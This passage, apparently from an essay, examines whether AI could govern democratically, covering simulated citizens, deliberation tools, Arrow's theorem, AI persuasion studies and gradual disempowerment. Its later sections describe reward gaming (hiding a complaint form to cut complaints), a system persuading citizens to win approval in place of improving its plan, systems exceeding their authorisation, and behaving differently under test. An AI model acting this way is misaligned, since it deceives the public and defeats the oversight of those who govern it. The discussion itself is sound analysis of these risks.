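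A cheaper method is to simulate groups instead of individuals. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) tests a model that needs no interviews. The model correctly predicted which way groups differed 84.3% of the time, compared with 76.8% for a statistical model based on demographic facts. On new questions from familiar kinds of survey, about 4.5% of its predicted answers would have had to change to match the real ones, against 5.6% for a forecast that used only the national result.

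Researchers have begun to apply such methods to policy. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) uses simulated adults with different levels of skill to evaluate Canada's national AI strategy. But a simulation's results depend on who appears in its data and how accurately the model represents them. Panagopoulou (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and democracy*, argues that governing by the available data is never neutral, because the data are incomplete and often biased.

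### Preferences that form in debate

The second step of the critics' argument overlooks the objection that people form their preferences while they debate. The Habermas Machine provides some of the best evidence for this objection. In an online assembly of 200 people representative of the British population, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51% after deliberation. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, while views on Brexit did not change. A system measuring opinion on asylum would have found a majority for one policy before deliberation and a bare majority for the other afterwards.

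*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports a deeper objection from Volpe, who thinks a system designed to maximise consensus may conflict with the purpose of deliberation. In Volpe's reading of Habermas, people should not structure a debate around reaching agreement. A group might learn more from a clear account of why it disagrees, although the Habermas Machine can write one of those too.

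Defenders of automation can reply that a system could organise the debate and measure opinion at the end. Tessler and colleagues suggest how this might work for 1,000 residents. The system would first seek common ground within 100 groups of ten, then among ten groups at a time, and finally among the ten resulting clusters. Residents could inspect the statements at each stage. Nobody has yet shown that this works at such a scale, and a statement acceptable to 1,000 people may have little substance.

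Even this plan requires people to read, write and come back. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes that AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, because human attention limits how many people can take part. In *Ten Ways AI Will Change Democracy* (2023), the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that an AI system that voted for people would greatly increase participation but make them less engaged in understanding politics.

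A system could also try to predict what citizens would think after a debate. However, in five psychology experiments, even the best simulations of Americans exaggerated the effects on people by a median factor of 4.9. None of the experiments was a political debate, but a simulated assembly with the same fault would show large shifts in opinion where real people barely changed their minds. For now, the reply is convincing only if real citizens hold the debate.

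### Arrow's theorem and the choice of a method

A system with an accurate record of every citizen's settled preferences would still need a method of combining them. Suppose a city can afford only one of three projects, and its citizens rank them as follows.

| Share of citizens | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Housing loans | Flood defences | Schools |
| 35% | Schools | Flood defences | Housing loans |
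| 25% | Flood defences | Schools | Housing loans |

If the project with the most first choices wins, the city funds housing loans. If the city drops the project with the fewest first choices and holds a run-off between the other two, schools beat housing loans 60% to 40%. If it compares the projects in pairs, flood defences win, because 60% prefer them to housing loans and 65% prefer them to schools. Each method is arguably fair, and better data about the citizens would not change any of the results.

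Comparing options in pairs can also fail to produce a winner. If three equal groups rank three projects A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then two-thirds of people prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A.

Arrow's theorem, which Arandjelovic cited against AI legislators, rules out any method that avoids every problem of this kind. In 1951 Arrow listed these conditions for a method of combining rankings, and proved that none can meet them all when there are three or more options:

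- It works whatever rankings people have.
- If everybody prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too.
- The collective order of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- There is no one person whose preferences always decide the result.

Whoever designs the system must therefore decide which condition to give up. The Habermas Machine uses the Schulze method, which compares statements in pairs and resolves cycles but gives up the third condition. In an earlier system, its designers had also tried one approach that gave everybody's preferences equal weight and another that considered only the member who disagreed most. Tessler and colleagues note that designers could adjust the method to give minorities more influence. Such an adjustment can decide who wins, so an engineer who makes it is making a political decision.

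One reply is that countries manage to govern themselves despite the theorem. Another is that the theorem covers only rankings, and a system could also estimate how strongly people feel and choose the project with the greatest total benefit. But this assumes that strength of feeling can be compared between people, which Tessler and colleagues call questionable, and it would give people a reason to exaggerate.

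The best reply is that citizens could choose the method themselves. A government could put the rules of an automated system to a vote, as New Zealand did in 1993 when its voters chose a proportional electoral system. This would answer the objection that engineers had imposed their own values, but only because people would have made the most important value judgement before the system began.

### Systems that change people's minds

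If a system learns what citizens want by talking to them, it may also change what they want. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) tested how strong this influence can be. People in Britain rated their agreement with a policy, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader without being told which, and then rated their agreement again.

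The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who chose the topics and spent about eight hours preparing. They raised agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI raised it by 4.6 points more. Of the people who had opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the different groups of human persuaders. In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. AI increased the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

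AI's advantage came largely from the quantity of information it could supply. When the researchers limited its messages to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Conversations with more factual claims tended to be more persuasive, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. People were also very poor at noticing their partner's false claims.

Suppose a government rewards a system for making decisions that citizens support. If 45% of people support the system's plan, and it talks to everyone else and changes the minds of 48% of them, support will rise to about 71%. The system could earn its reward this way without improving the plan. The 71% figure is only an illustration, because the people in the experiments were paid volunteers who heard no counterarguments from friends or opposition parties.

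The effect also fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again after five to ten months, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A government could therefore guard against temporary majorities by measuring opinion again several months later, though nobody knows whether repeated conversations would have a more lasting effect.

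Defenders of automation can point out that ministers, newspapers and companies try to change people's minds too. A government could also separate the tasks by barring the system that measures opinion from arguing for anything. The Habermas Machine is encouraging here, since Tessler and colleagues found no sign that a slant in its statements had caused the changes in people's views.

Influence is part of any real debate, so it cannot be wrong in itself. It is more dangerous when the persuader also makes the decision and has no rival. Ministers face opponents who want their jobs, but a government that relied on one AI system would have to create opposition to it deliberately. Giving every side its own AI would help, but Hackenburg and colleagues warn that developers could still favour some sides by deciding which positions their models can be used to argue for.

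### Uncertainty about the system's goals

A ban on persuasion works only if the system obeys it. Developers train advanced AI by rewarding good results, and it may learn a goal other than the one they intended if that goal earned the same rewards. For example, a housing system rewarded for reducing complaints might make better decisions, or it might make the complaint form harder to find. In 2026, developers reported that some of their systems had gone beyond what they were authorised to do.

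Testing can reduce this uncertainty, but only to a limited extent. If a system makes 1,000 test decisions without departing from its goal, a standard calculation gives 95% confidence that it departs from that goal in fewer than about 0.3% of cases. An agency that makes a million decisions a year could still face up to about 3,000 departures. Even this estimate assumes that the tests resemble real cases and that the system behaves the same way when it detects a test.

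A person can check a summary of five opinions against the originals, but few people could do so with 1,000. Tessler and colleagues suggest using other AI systems to criticise the summary, or dividing the work into parts small enough for people to check. They say the general problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people set for them is unsolved.

Like Al Olama's reason for his red line, this uncertainty comes from ignorance about the technology, which better methods of inspecting AI systems may remove. For now, experts disagree about how likely a capable system is to pursue the wrong goal, and they have no long record from which to calculate the odds. A government that let such a system control its own targets would be taking a risk it could not measure.

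Ministers, like AI systems, can have hidden goals, and they are harder to test. But ministers depend on officials, judges and colleagues who have goals of their own and may refuse to help. If copies of one system did all of those jobs, a fault in its goals could affect every part of the government at once.

### Gradual loss of human influence

People could also lose control without any system pursuing the wrong goal. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

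1. States need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gives people influence beyond their votes.
2. As AI becomes cheaper and better at this work, companies and governments that use it will have an advantage over those that don't.
3. As states come to need people less, they have less reason to respond to them.
4. Losses in one area make losses in others more likely, for example when companies that employ few people use their profits to influence laws.
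5. People may therefore lose most of their influence through a series of changes that each seemed reasonable, and may be unable to get it back.

The first step has some historical support. Many political scientists think governments that rely on oil revenue are less accountable because they depend less on taxing their citizens, although others dispute this. The later steps are predictions that assume AI will replace people in most kinds of work and that voters will not use their remaining power to stop the process or to share the profits.

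One reply is that human governments have never been easy to predict or control. For most of history, most people had little influence over their rulers, even though the rulers needed their labour. Democracies also start wars and cause financial crises that few of their citizens want. An automated government that published its rules and kept complete records might be easier to control than many governments run by people. AI could also help citizens read budgets, follow what officials do and organise against them.

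Dependence on people does not guarantee good government, as the reply shows, but it can still help. In August 1991, the leaders of a coup in Moscow ordered special forces to attack the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed partly because those forces refused. A government that needed no soldiers or officials would not face this obstacle.

Gradual change also threatens the backup that Sætra's defence relies on. If an agency automates its housing decisions and no longer employs anyone who has made one, it may keep the legal right to switch the system off but have nobody ready to take over the work.
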